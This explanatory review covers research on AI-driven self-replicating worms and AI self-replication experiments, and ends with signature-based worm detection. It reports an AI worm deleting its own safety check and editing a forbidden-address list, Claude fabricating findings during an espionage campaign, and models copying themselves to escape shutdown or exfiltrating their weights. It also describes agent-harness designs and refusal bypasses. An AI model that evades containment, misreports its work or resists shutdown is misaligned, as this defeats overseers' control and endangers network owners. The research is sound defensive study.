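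AI can also adapt a worm before release. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) had one model propose texts for a worm, another imitate how agents summarise and paraphrase what they pass on, and a third judge whether the result would still work. The resulting worm crossed between different agent systems in a chain of three hops, without anyone tailoring it to each system. The models did part of the worm author's work, but the adaptation still happened at design time. The infected agents did not need to select particular targets, because they spread the text through their normal messages.

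### The 2025 espionage campaign

The prompt worms copy themselves but barely adapt, whereas the AI agent used in an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025 adapted without copying itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them.

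People chose the target organisations. Claude then mapped their networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits for them, and worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also decided whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and what data to take.

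The AI was clearly working out routes at run time, and the operators' software adjusted later requests based on what earlier ones had found. The AI would probably pass the closed-route test, although Anthropic does not describe a blocked attempt and what Claude did next. But the campaign was not a worm. Anthropic reports no self-copying, and moving between machines inside a network is not in itself replication. The operators also depended on Anthropic accounts, which the company banned as it found them.

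Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a discovery. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and the operators had to check Claude's results carefully. An adaptive worm would have nobody to check its results. A false entry in its notes would undermine every later plan that relied on it, including those of any replicas that inherited the notes.

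## The Toronto experiment with an AI-driven worm

The worm that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026 both adapted and copied itself, unlike the espionage agent and the prompt worms. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 hosts. On average, it took control of 23 hosts and set up working replicas on 20 of them.

The researchers wanted to know whether a worm could spread by composing its attacks as it went (generated logic) instead of using prewritten ones like an ordinary worm (encoded logic). In their view, the difference matters most for misconfigurations, weak passwords and mistakes in custom-built software. These vary from machine to machine, so no single prewritten attack fits them all.

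### The test network

The 33 hosts were virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on the researchers' servers. They imitated a company's network, with 25 Linux machines, four Windows servers and four small devices, including a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each host, chosen from public catalogues of the flaws and techniques that attackers commonly use. Only ten hosts had a catalogued software flaw as the first way in. Most of the others had misconfigurations, faulty web applications, or passwords that the worm could guess or find on another machine. WannaCry could have entered only the one host that had the Windows flaw it exploited.

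The worm started on a single machine that the researchers had already infected. It had no information about the network's layout, the software on the other hosts or their weaknesses, though the researchers supplied a login for at least two hosts. They counted a host as exploited only if the worm gained administrator rights there. This standard is strict, since a worm can often copy itself with fewer rights.

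The researchers used an open-weight model published in 2025, compressed to fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and did not retrain it. They withheld the model's name and much of the harness to avoid helping attackers, so other scientists must apply for access before they can repeat the experiment.

A worm that can edit its own code can also corrupt its own logs, so the researchers did not rely on the logs alone. After each run, a separate script logged in to every machine and looked for running replicas, back doors and traces of replicas that had stopped. Another check tested whether each back door gave administrator rights. The published counts of exploited hosts and replicas are those on which the logs and the checks agreed. The findings on whether the worm had identified the right weakness and why an attack failed are less certain, because the researchers had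 another language model judge both from the records.

### The harness

Small models do badly at this work without help. When a model has one general instruction and free use of its tools, command output soon crowds the goal out of its context, and it attempts steps in the wrong order. The harness therefore divides an attack into eight phases. In the first five, the worm finds the hosts on the network, examines one, gains a foothold on it, looks for a way to get administrator rights, and then gets them. The last three deal with copying. Before each phase, the harness checks that the worm has achieved the aim of the previous one.

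Within a phase, the harness sends the model several different prompts for each action. It uses one to get a plan and another to have the model compare the plan with the record of past commands and remove anything that has already failed. Further prompts have the model choose and use a tool, summarise the result, and judge whether the attack is making progress. After several negative judgements in a row, the harness makes the model switch to a different hypothesis about the host's weakness. Each phase also has a limited number of steps. A worm that uses them all without getting into a host, or without getting administrator rights there, has to look for another target.

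The memory holds separate notes on the whole operation, each host, and each suspected weakness. The harness also translates common error messages into plain advice, adds relevant guidance from a library of attack techniques, and looks up documented vulnerabilities in a database.

Replicas coordinate with one another. Each reserves a host before attacking it, and a new replica learns from its parent which targets remain. When one replica finds a password, the others can use it almost at once. Without this sharing, each replica would learn only from its own experience. The sharing solves that problem only partly, because what Guan and colleagues describe mostly concerns passwords and targets, so a replica may still repeat a mistake that another has made.

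### What the model contributed

Much of the harness is fixed logic. The researchers added a rule, written in ordinary code, that forces a change of approach after repeated failures, because the model otherwise persisted with hopeless attacks. They also wrote the copying tools, because the model kept making syntax errors when it tried to install the worm on minimal systems. A sceptic could say that the researchers did much of the adapting in advance, as Robert Morris did for his 1988 worm.

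But the rule determines only when the worm gives up on an approach. The Morris worm then tried the next item on a list written by its author, whereas the Toronto worm's model had to propose the next idea from its notes about that host. The model also wrote much of the attack code, and the worm exploited catalogued flaws about as often without Metasploit, a standard toolkit of ready-made exploits, as with it. Still, the library and the database supplied a good deal of the technical knowledge. Guan and colleagues think that small models can already make the necessary decisions but lack information, which the harness supplies.

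The worm counts as adaptive whether its adaptability comes mainly from the model or from the harness, because the definition applies to the two together. Their relative contributions matter more for predicting who could build such a worm, since anyone can download the model but somebody has to write the harness. The researchers report no runs without the forced changes of approach, and none with a different model in the same harness, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The harness may also become less important. Gadi Evron, who runs the AI security company Knostic, says in CSO Online's *AI worm prototype shows attackers don’t need Mythos* (2026) that new models can do from a prompt what their predecessors needed a harness to do.

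The clearest evidence that the model itself adapted comes from unplanned incidents. On one host, the worm's encrypted downloads failed because the environment where it had to install its software lacked a security certificate used elsewhere on the test network. Although its instructions did not cover certificates, the worm identified the missing one as the cause, switched to unencrypted downloads and finished the installation.

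The researchers had also given the worm a check meant to prevent anyone from accidentally running it outside the laboratory. A bug in the check made new replicas quit on certain operating systems. Several times, the parent replica read the error message, found the check in the new replica's code, deleted it and tried again successfully. WannaCry's copies could not remove the address check that had stopped them. The Toronto worm also edited a list of forbidden addresses to remove a machine it was about to attack. The real containment was outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it, and it held throughout.

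These incidents resemble the closed-route test, in which a tester blocks a program's way forward and sees whether it finds another. But they mostly concern copying, and Guan and colleagues do not say how often they occurred. The main results don't show whether the worm would pass such a test either, because the researchers list only one planned way of taking over each host. The worm found ways into many different machines, but the researchers did not test whether it could find another way into the same machine after the first was closed.

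### Results

In an average run, the worm found the planted weakness on 31.3 hosts, gained administrator rights on 23.1 and started a replica on 20.4. It typically reached the fifth generation, counting the first copy as generation zero, and two of the 15 runs reached the seventh. It needed about five days to reach half the network, far longer than older worms would have taken.

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 hosts out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% is probably the share of the 31.3 hosts where the worm had identified the weakness, since 23.1 divided by 31.3 is 73.8%. The Hacker News' *Researchers build self-replicating AI* (2026) comes closer to this reading, giving the figure as a share of the hosts the worm actively targeted. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, repeats it as a share of the whole network. CSO Online reports that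 the worm spread to 27 of the 33 hosts, but that is an above-average result from a single run that the researchers chose as an illustration.

Despite these totals, most individual attacks failed. The worm identified the weakness in 82% of its attempts on a host, and exploitation succeeded 44% of the time. The 44% probably excludes attempts in which the worm had not identified the weakness, because the counts for individual hosts add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. Once the worm controlled a host, it started a replica there 88% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.82 × 0.44 × 0.88 = 0.32, so roughly one attempt in three produced a replica. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, gets about 37% by weighting each host's exploitation rate equally. He suggests that the task could serve as a test for future open-weight models, since the current result is high enough to cause concern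 but leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Success rates also varied widely between hosts. The worm took over one machine with a faulty web application in all 15 attempts. It took over another machine only once in 54 attempts, although that machine had the well-known flaw behind the 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. On the host with the flaw that WannaCry exploited, it succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts. WannaCry would probably have done better on that host because it carried a ready-made exploit, but it could not have entered any of the others.

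### Failures and repeated attempts

In 66% of failed exploitations, the worm had found the right weakness and picked a suitable technique, but its code or commands were faulty. It mismatched quotation marks, gave a tool the wrong options, or failed to pass the result of one step to the next. In another 25%, it identified the type of weakness on the host but could not find its exact location. When it did not identify the weakness at all, it had mostly hallucinated flaws or focused on ordinary services that were not at fault.

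The worm succeeded most often at gaining administrator rights on Linux machines it could already use (72%) and at attacking network services (63%). Its success rates against web applications, against Windows and with stolen passwords were between 34% and 49%. Guan and colleagues suggest that most of what a model learns about Windows assumes the use of windows and menus, whereas the worm had to use text commands. The password attacks depended on whether the worm had already found the right password on another machine, much as Shai-Hulud depends on the keys it happens to find.

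Repeated attempts made up for many of these failures. Faulty code is partly a matter of chance, so a second replica attacking the same host may write code that works. If each attempt independently has a one-in-three chance of success, at least one of three will succeed about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). The worm took over the simulated camera in only 10 of 33 attempts, but probably in 10 of the 15 runs, because replicas skip hosts that another replica already controls.

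Retrying helped much less against the hardest hosts, such as the one with the Equifax flaw. It could also make matters worse, as some correct attacks failed because the target had stopped responding, probably due to an earlier replica's attempt. The worm could keep retrying because nobody was trying to stop it. The host counts imply about 44 failed attacks per run, any of which might have alerted somebody on a monitored network. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, makes a similar point in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), where he calls AI systems "unpredictable and clumsy" and says that their odd behaviour can set off defences.

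One run went very differently because the researchers had accidentally packaged a file containing the test network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its replicas and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the replicas down but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. The researchers reasonably left this run out of the results, but since the worm's methods were the same as in the other runs, it shows how much a worm's reach can depend on a single lucky find.

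### Flaws disclosed after training

Three of the hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026. The model's training had already ended, so the information about these flaws had to come from the harness's database. The worm gained full control of these hosts in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. For two of the flaws, a single document containing public exploit instructions was enough.

The worm therefore turned published instructions into working attacks on particular machines. It did not discover anything new about these flaws, and the researchers say it does not look for zero-days. The test network had no internet connection, although Goldman describes the worm as reading new security advisories online in real time. A worm on the open internet could presumably download the same documents, but the experiment did not test this. Two of the flaws were useful only to someone who could already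 log in to the machine, so the worm first needed a working password for it.

Even so, the result weakens the assumption that a worm's list of routes will not grow after release. Conficker's creators had to write each new route and send it to their copies, whereas the Toronto worm needed only a description of the flaw. That description could come from someone unaware of the worm who was trying to help defenders.

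### The source of computing power

Guan and colleagues say the worm can sustain itself on stolen hardware. When it takes over a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installs the model there, and replicas on weaker machines send their queries to that copy. The attacker then pays nothing for each new infection, and defenders cannot stop the worm by closing an account with an AI company.

In the main runs, the model ran instead on 30 graphics processors outside the test networks, shared among all the runs, because the researchers did not have enough processors to equip 15 networks at once. Each replica passed its queries back through its parent, its parent's parent and so on to the first machine, which was connected to the shared processors. Disconnecting that machine would have cut every replica off from the model, so the worm had a single point of failure in these runs, although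 the researchers say it has none.

The researchers separately tested the missing step, in which the worm installs the model on a host and starts a replica that uses it. They attached real graphics processors to the five hosts meant to have them and gave the worm administrator passwords for those hosts. The worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), compared with 30 of 32 for ordinary replication, which doesn't include installing the model. Most of the difference came from the extra software that must work before a model can answer queries.

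The experiment therefore showed a worm spreading for a week on borrowed processors and a worm installing its own model on a captured machine. It did not show a worm spreading across a network using only captured processors. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the worm might have spread more slowly if it had started with a single processor. The shared processors let each run make about ten queries at once, a capacity the researchers compare to that of a worm that already controls a few suitable machines. Five of the 33 hosts stood in for machines with such processors, probably a larger share than on most office networks.

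### The worm on a real network

The test network was very easy for a worm to spread through. Every host was vulnerable and could reach every other host. None ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and nobody was watching for attacks. The researchers chose this design to study how well the worm could analyse and exploit a machine, not whether it could find a few weak machines among many secure ones or survive once defenders noticed it. The 70% figure is therefore not a forecast for a real company's network. The researchers also did not run an ordinary worm with a large exploit library on the same network, so the experiment can't show how much further this worm spread because it could adapt.

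Several outside experts focused on this gap. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, told Goldman that passwords, monitoring and other defences could dramatically change the outcome. He also expects defenders to notice a worm that moves large model files across a network, although this advantage will shrink as models get smaller. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, says that worms spread less easily on real networks because those networks are inconsistent. He thinks that in the near term, attackers are more likely to use AI for parts of an attack, such as choosing exploits.

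Others were more alarmed that such a modest model was enough. Earlier evaluators had mostly judged small open-weight models too weak for this kind of attack. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos", referring to a model that Anthropic had released only to a limited group because of its hacking ability. Daniel dos Santos of the security company Forescout told CSO Online that many available models, in the right harness, are already good enough to find and exploit vulnerabilities. In a study earlier in 2026, his team had found that versions small enough to run on a single processor still did poorly, which fits the Toronto team's view that the harness made the difference.

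Guan and colleagues respond that the limitations concern the maturity of their prototype, not whether such a worm is possible. They deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and it left recognisable traces, but they warn that an attacker could use the same model to avoid detection. They also expect better models to make fewer coding errors. This is a good answer to doubts that an adaptive worm can work at all, but it is less convincing as support for their claim that the process is self-sustaining regardless of the model's capability. A worm survives only if it enters new hosts at least as fast as defenders clean old ones, and nobody was cleaning hosts in these runs.

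Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, has at times made claims that go beyond the experiment's results. He told the New York Times, in the story that The Star reprinted, that defending against such a worm would take a perfectly secure system. No single patch would stop the worm, but his team wrote in its own summary of the work that even basic segmentation, dividing a network into parts that cannot freely communicate, would substantially limit the worm's reach.

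Guan and colleagues justify publishing the work by arguing that criminals and governments are probably doing similar research already, and that keeping quiet would have left defenders unprepared. They consulted Canadian authorities before publication. David Lie, a Toronto computer scientist who commented on the manuscript but did not work on the worm, calls it a "wake-up call" in an interview for *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026). He adds that defenders can use the same technology to find and fix weaknesses. Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the security company RunSybil, told Goldman that most organisations already know of more vulnerabilities than they can fix, so the difficulty is deciding which ones would give an attacker control.

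The researchers started every run themselves and gave the worm its goal. Papernot stressed in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that a person launches the agent, even though it can then replicate by itself. The experiment is therefore evidence about what happens after somebody releases an adaptive worm, but not about how likely an AI system is to start spreading unprompted.

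## Other experiments on AI self-replication

Three other groups have had AI models copy themselves, or another model, onto new machines. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave their models access to the second machine, so the models only had to make the copy. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, required its models to break into the new machine first. Anthropic looked at whether copies could run on household devices instead of expensive servers. Each group told its models to replicate and made some part of the task easier than it would be outside a laboratory.

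### Copying onto an accessible machine

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues asked 32 AI systems to make a running copy of themselves on a device they could already access. The copy had to do everything the original could, and keep working if the original was switched off. This meant logging in to the target, transferring the model's weights and the harness, installing any missing software, and starting the model and harness. The machines were containers, a lightweight kind of virtual machine.

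Eleven of the 32 systems replicated themselves in at least one of their ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own, generally stronger models could complete only a few of the steps that replication requires. Pan and colleagues suspect the harness explains much of the difference, and complain that the two companies published too little about their harnesses. The Fudan harness, which contained nothing specific to replication, made the model state what it understood, what it still lacked and what it had learned, then plan three steps ahead.

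*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), an earlier Fudan paper, refers in its title to a limit that several international statements say AI should not cross. The researchers told each system to "replicate yourself" and left it to work. The title suggests more than the study showed, because the systems copied themselves only to a machine provided for the purpose, while the worry behind the limit is that copies might spread to machines nobody meant them to have.

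The systems therefore didn't have to choose targets or work out how to get in, but Pan and colleagues describe them exploring the machine, planning the copy and changing the plan when something went wrong, sometimes by shutting down other programs that were in the way. In a harder version, the target had missing software tools, restricted network access or too little disk space, and some attempts still succeeded. This is fairly close to the closed-route test, except that the obstacles hindered copying rather than entry. Even if the access was too generous, modest models, most of them released in 2024, could already handle the copying unaided.

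### Breaking in first

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Palisade in which the agent had to enter a new machine through a web application with one planted flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to obtain a login stored in the application, gain administrator rights, and then install and start a model on the machine. The prompt included the target's address but did not identify the flaw or explain how to exploit it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered queries.

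The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and cannot access their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The Decoder describes this as simulated replication. The success rates below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
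|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
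| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The 81% for Opus 4.6 measures how well a strong model can start an outbreak of a weaker one. Opus produced a working copy of Qwen, and if that copy had attacked the next machine, it would have had only Qwen's abilities. Qwen succeeded 19% of the time on the same target.

Jamieson O'Reilly, the security tester who also commented on the Toronto worm, objects in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the researchers had planted the flaws for the models to find. He adds that malware has copied itself for decades, but that as far as he knows nobody has done this in the wild with a locally run language model. Air and colleagues acknowledge that they planted the flaws. They add that each target had one easy flaw and none of the usual defences, such as web application firewalls or intrusion detection software. The applications also stored logins where real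 ones rarely keep them, so a real attacker would usually need more steps to get from the application to the underlying machine.

This objection makes the break-in rates a much less reliable guide to real networks, but it barely affects the evidence of progress in copying. Opus 4 gained administrator rights in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies, while Opus 4.6 gained them in 35 of 36 and produced 29. Opus 4 could already do the hacking, so nearly all the improvement over those nine months was in moving a very large model to an unfamiliar machine and getting it to run.

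The reported success rates leave out refusals. Counting them as failures would cut GPT-5.4's rate to 15% and Qwen3.6-27B's to 27%. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of ability, because the researchers could often get around a refusal by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. But refusals would matter for a worm built on an unmodified model, because a replica that refuses spreads no further. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time on the first target, never on the second and 78% of the time on a third set.

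### A chain across four countries

A copy that answers queries may still be unable to make another copy. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine after a successful run and used it to attack a target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of attempts at this second hop and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. The copies gained administrator rights more often at the later hops than at the first, so they had not become worse at hacking. Most failures came after the agent had gained these rights, while it was handing over the copying job, transferring the weights or starting the model.

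If each copy had one attempt, the chance of completing all three hops would be roughly 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or one in a thousand. That is a low success rate for a worm, but a real worm would make repeated attempts, as the Toronto worm did.

The researchers also ran a chain on rented machines in four countries. They started Qwen3.6-27B in Canada with one prompt and left it alone. It broke into a machine in the United States, installed itself there and started the copy with the same prompt. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each. The researchers then ended the experiment, though the last copy could have continued. One successful chain isn't enough to estimate how often such chains would succeed.

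Each of the three machines had a different flaw, so a worm with a single exploit could have compromised at most one of them. To compromise all three, a worm would have needed someone to supply all three exploits in advance. The prompt, however, contained no exploit code and no information about the later targets. This is good evidence that a model small enough to run on one processor can work out for itself how to spread between machines, at least against simple flaws of well-known types.

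The chain did not test whether agents could choose targets, because the researchers had set up every machine so that the name "target-1" led to the next one and the same prompt worked at each hop. The experiment also could not test whether an agent would find another route after one closed, because each target had only one route. The agents did have some freedom in how they made the copy. In a minority of successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent noticed that the Qwen weights were publicly available and, without any suggestion to do so, downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, instead of transferring them from the attacking machine.

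Palisade's chain also partly fills a gap in the Toronto experiment. In the main Toronto runs, the replicas depended on processors outside the network, but each of Palisade's copies ran on the machine it had just taken over and needed nothing from its parent after the transfer. The researchers had rented every machine in the chain for its data-centre graphics processor, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck in the wild would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with such a processor, a step their experiment left out.

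Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about an AI getting out of control. The results fit that view quite well, because the models in these runs were good at breaking in through known kinds of flaws, which criminals can exploit without an AI that copies itself.

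### Household devices

An AI worm could spread to many more devices if it did not need data-centre processors. In a post from Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be months away from being capable enough to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. They tested different parts of this process separately.

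*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers tested whether such devices can run a useful model by splitting a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had four gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone. Together they ran it at 0.39 tokens a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). A token is a word or part of a word, so an agent that needed 300 tokens to consider and write one command would take about 13 minutes, and a hundred such commands would take most of a day.

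Experiments have also tested whether a model can get itself running on hardware it has not been prepared for. A model with nine billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. Ordinary worms are bad at this, as the Morris worm's trouble with Sun 3 machines showed. A program that can work out how to install itself could run on a much wider range of devices, provided it can get into them.

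The third test most closely resembled a worm. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, isolated them behind a firewall, and planted the program on one. The program had to find the other machines, copy itself to them, and set up a working AI model on each. Among the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

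Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, complained that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate self-replication. He pointed out that the researchers' software launched the AI programs, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. It also quotes a milder response from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

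Kurtzer is right about the missing login, and it matters more here than the planted flaws did in Palisade's experiment, where agents still had to discover how to get in. A worm with fixed propagation logic could use a port that requires no login just as well as an AI agent could, so the eight-device test provides no evidence about whether agents can improvise routes. Zhou and Freeman themselves describe the result as an upper bound on success against real devices. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed.

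The complaint that no self-replication took place also has some force, and the post acknowledges that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". GLM-5.2 was too large for the imitation devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server and was never copied onto them itself. Defenders would therefore have a machine to disconnect, as in the main Toronto runs, whereas the post warns that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off. That warning would apply to a model small enough to run on the devices and good enough to spread by itself, but none of the small models tested was good enough.

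Saxton's experiment illustrates how limited the smallest models still are. He installed the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the cheap computer that runs some devices in his house, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. One evening's test of one model proves little, but a worm that invented a host in the same way would waste its attack.

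The result on unfamiliar hardware survives the criticism, as does the finding that a large open-weight model can carry out the full copying sequence when nothing blocks it. The forecast is less well supported. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Matching it would mean passing the same simplified test, with the same open port. A small model would still have to get into real devices and run on them at a tolerable speed.

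Palisade's results offer some independent support for the trend. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained administrator rights in 81% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is the same size. The newer model also produced four working copies in 31 runs, while the older one produced none in 25, but with so few runs this second difference could be due to chance.

### Notes for later copies

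Unlike the other two groups, Anthropic also tested whether later copies can benefit from what earlier ones learned. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for their successors, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

The copies of a fixed worm don't improve in this way, and the Toronto worm's replicas mostly shared passwords and targets, not methods. A note on how to get a model running on a machine where that is difficult passes on a method, which can help a copy that has never seen that kind of machine. No one has to send out a new version of the program, as Conficker's creators did.

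The effect grows over a long chain. With a constant 45% chance of success and no second attempts, a line of copies would complete five setups in a row about 2% of the time (0.45⁵). At 84%, it would do so about 42% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because 84% is the best figure for a later generation, and the early copies in a real chain would succeed at the lower rate.

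The notes improved setup, but these results don't show whether they would help as much with breaking in. Installing a model on two identical TV boxes is nearly the same job, so instructions from the first should work on the second. Methods of breaking in vary more between machines, particularly when they depend on a carelessly chosen password or a faulty configuration. A detailed note might help a great deal if it describes a flaw in a popular device, but would be useless elsewhere if it describes a single company's server.

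Notes can also be wrong, and later copies inherit the errors. The rise in the success rate suggests that useful notes outweighed bad ones in Anthropic's setup task, where a copy can quickly find out whether a model runs. But if a copy wrongly concludes that a certain kind of host can't be entered, the mistake may persist for much longer, because later copies would have no reason to check.

### Instructions to spread

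Kurtzer's remaining objection, that the models had been told to spread, applies to the main tests of all three groups. As with the Toronto worm, the results show how well a model can replicate when asked, which Air and colleagues call capability, not how likely it is to start unprompted, which they call propensity.

Pan and colleagues examined the propensity to replicate in a separate scenario. They gave a system an unrelated task in an environment that revealed plans to shut it down, and they describe cases where it decided to copy itself first so that it could continue pursuing its long-term goal. The researchers had not told it to replicate, but they had built a situation in which replicating was a sensible step towards its assigned goal.

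Other experiments also suggest that whether a model tries to replicate depends on its situation. Air and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the conditions, compared with 0.5% in a control. They also report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, and conclude that current systems may not yet have any lasting motivation to replicate. For now, an outbreak is more likely to start with a person who runs the program and tells it to spread than with a model that does so unprompted.

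## Why signatures catch fixed worms and may miss adaptive ones

Defenders have to recognise a self-replicating program before they can remove it. Against worms, they have relied heavily on signatures taken from one captured copy. How well such a signature would work against an AI agent depends on what the signature describes.

### What a signature describes

The simplest signature is a file hash, a short number calculated from every byte of a file. Identical files have the same hash, and different files almost never do, so a match is close to proof that two files are identical. CHAINDROP's main file was the same in every package, so a single hash could identify it in hundreds of them. But changing even one character of a file produces a completely different hash, so defenders need a new one whenever the file changes.

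A byte pattern is a sequence of bytes that appears in a program or in the traffic it sends. Intrusion detection systems compare network traffic with a list of these patterns. A pattern still matches when the rest of the message changes. Some systems can block the exploit before a copy of the worm reaches the machine.

A vulnerability signature describes the flaw instead of any particular attack on it. Suppose a program reserves space for a name of 64 characters and doesn't check the length of what it receives. Every exploit of this flaw has to send a longer name, so the rule "no names over 64 characters" stops all of them, including those nobody has written yet. Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) explain in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* that a vulnerability defines the set of all inputs that exploit it. The signature describes that set. Real flaws are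 often harder to describe than this one, and a careless description will block harmless messages or let some exploits through.

Defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour, such as one machine contacting hundreds of others within a minute. They can do this without knowing the program's code, but legitimate programs sometimes behave the same way.

### Why a worm that changes its shape keeps some bytes

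Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) showed in *Polygraph* that byte patterns can still catch polymorphic worms, which alter their own bytes with each copy. An exploit works only if the target program reads it in a particular way, so some of its bytes have to stay the same. Some of these bytes belong to the protocol, the format that the target expects, and others give the memory address that makes the target run the attacker's code. A worm can scramble much of the rest, but changing these bytes would usually make the exploit fail.

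These fragments may be only a few bytes long, and a signature made from just one would match a lot of harmless traffic. Polygraph therefore builds each signature from several fragments. A given two-byte fragment appears in about 1.5% of random messages a thousand bytes long, while three such fragments appear together in only three or four messages in a million. Real traffic isn't random, so the true figures would differ, but combining fragments has the same advantage. When Newsome and colleagues tried the method on a range of polymorphic worms, the signatures missed few attacks and raised few false alarms.

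Polygraph succeeds because all the copies of a worm attack the same flaw in much the same way.

### The argument that adaptive worms escape

Signatures recognise a threat by a feature that stays the same from one infection to the next. A fixed worm reuses its exploit, so a signature of that exploit can catch later infections. An adaptive agent can write a different exploit for the same flaw, attack another flaw, or find a valid password and log in without exploiting any software. A signature taken from one infection may therefore not match the next, which is an argument against relying on signatures.

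I​t is a reasonable argument, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "AI worms will be undetectable".

### Whether detection needs a constant

Even with ordinary viruses, no program can detect every one without error. Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study viruses, published a proof of this in 1987. Suppose a detector could always determine correctly whether a program would spread. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, does nothing if the detector predicts it will spread, and spreads otherwise. The detector would be wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

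Cohen's proof shows that no detector can be right about every possible program. It doesn't show that any particular virus is undetectable, and antivirus software has been useful for decades despite it. A detector could even catch every virus by flagging every program, though it would be useless. The proof also doesn't depend on AI, since its counterexample, a program that does the opposite of what the detector predicts, needs only a few fixed lines besides the detector. It therefore can't explain why an AI agent would be harder to catch than WannaCry.

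Signatures need something in the worm to stay constant, but some other detection methods rely on what is constant in the defender's own network. A defender can record normal activity on the network and investigate departures from it, or plant a decoy file that no employee has any reason to open, so that opening it raises an alarm whichever program is responsible.

### Whether the exploit supplies it

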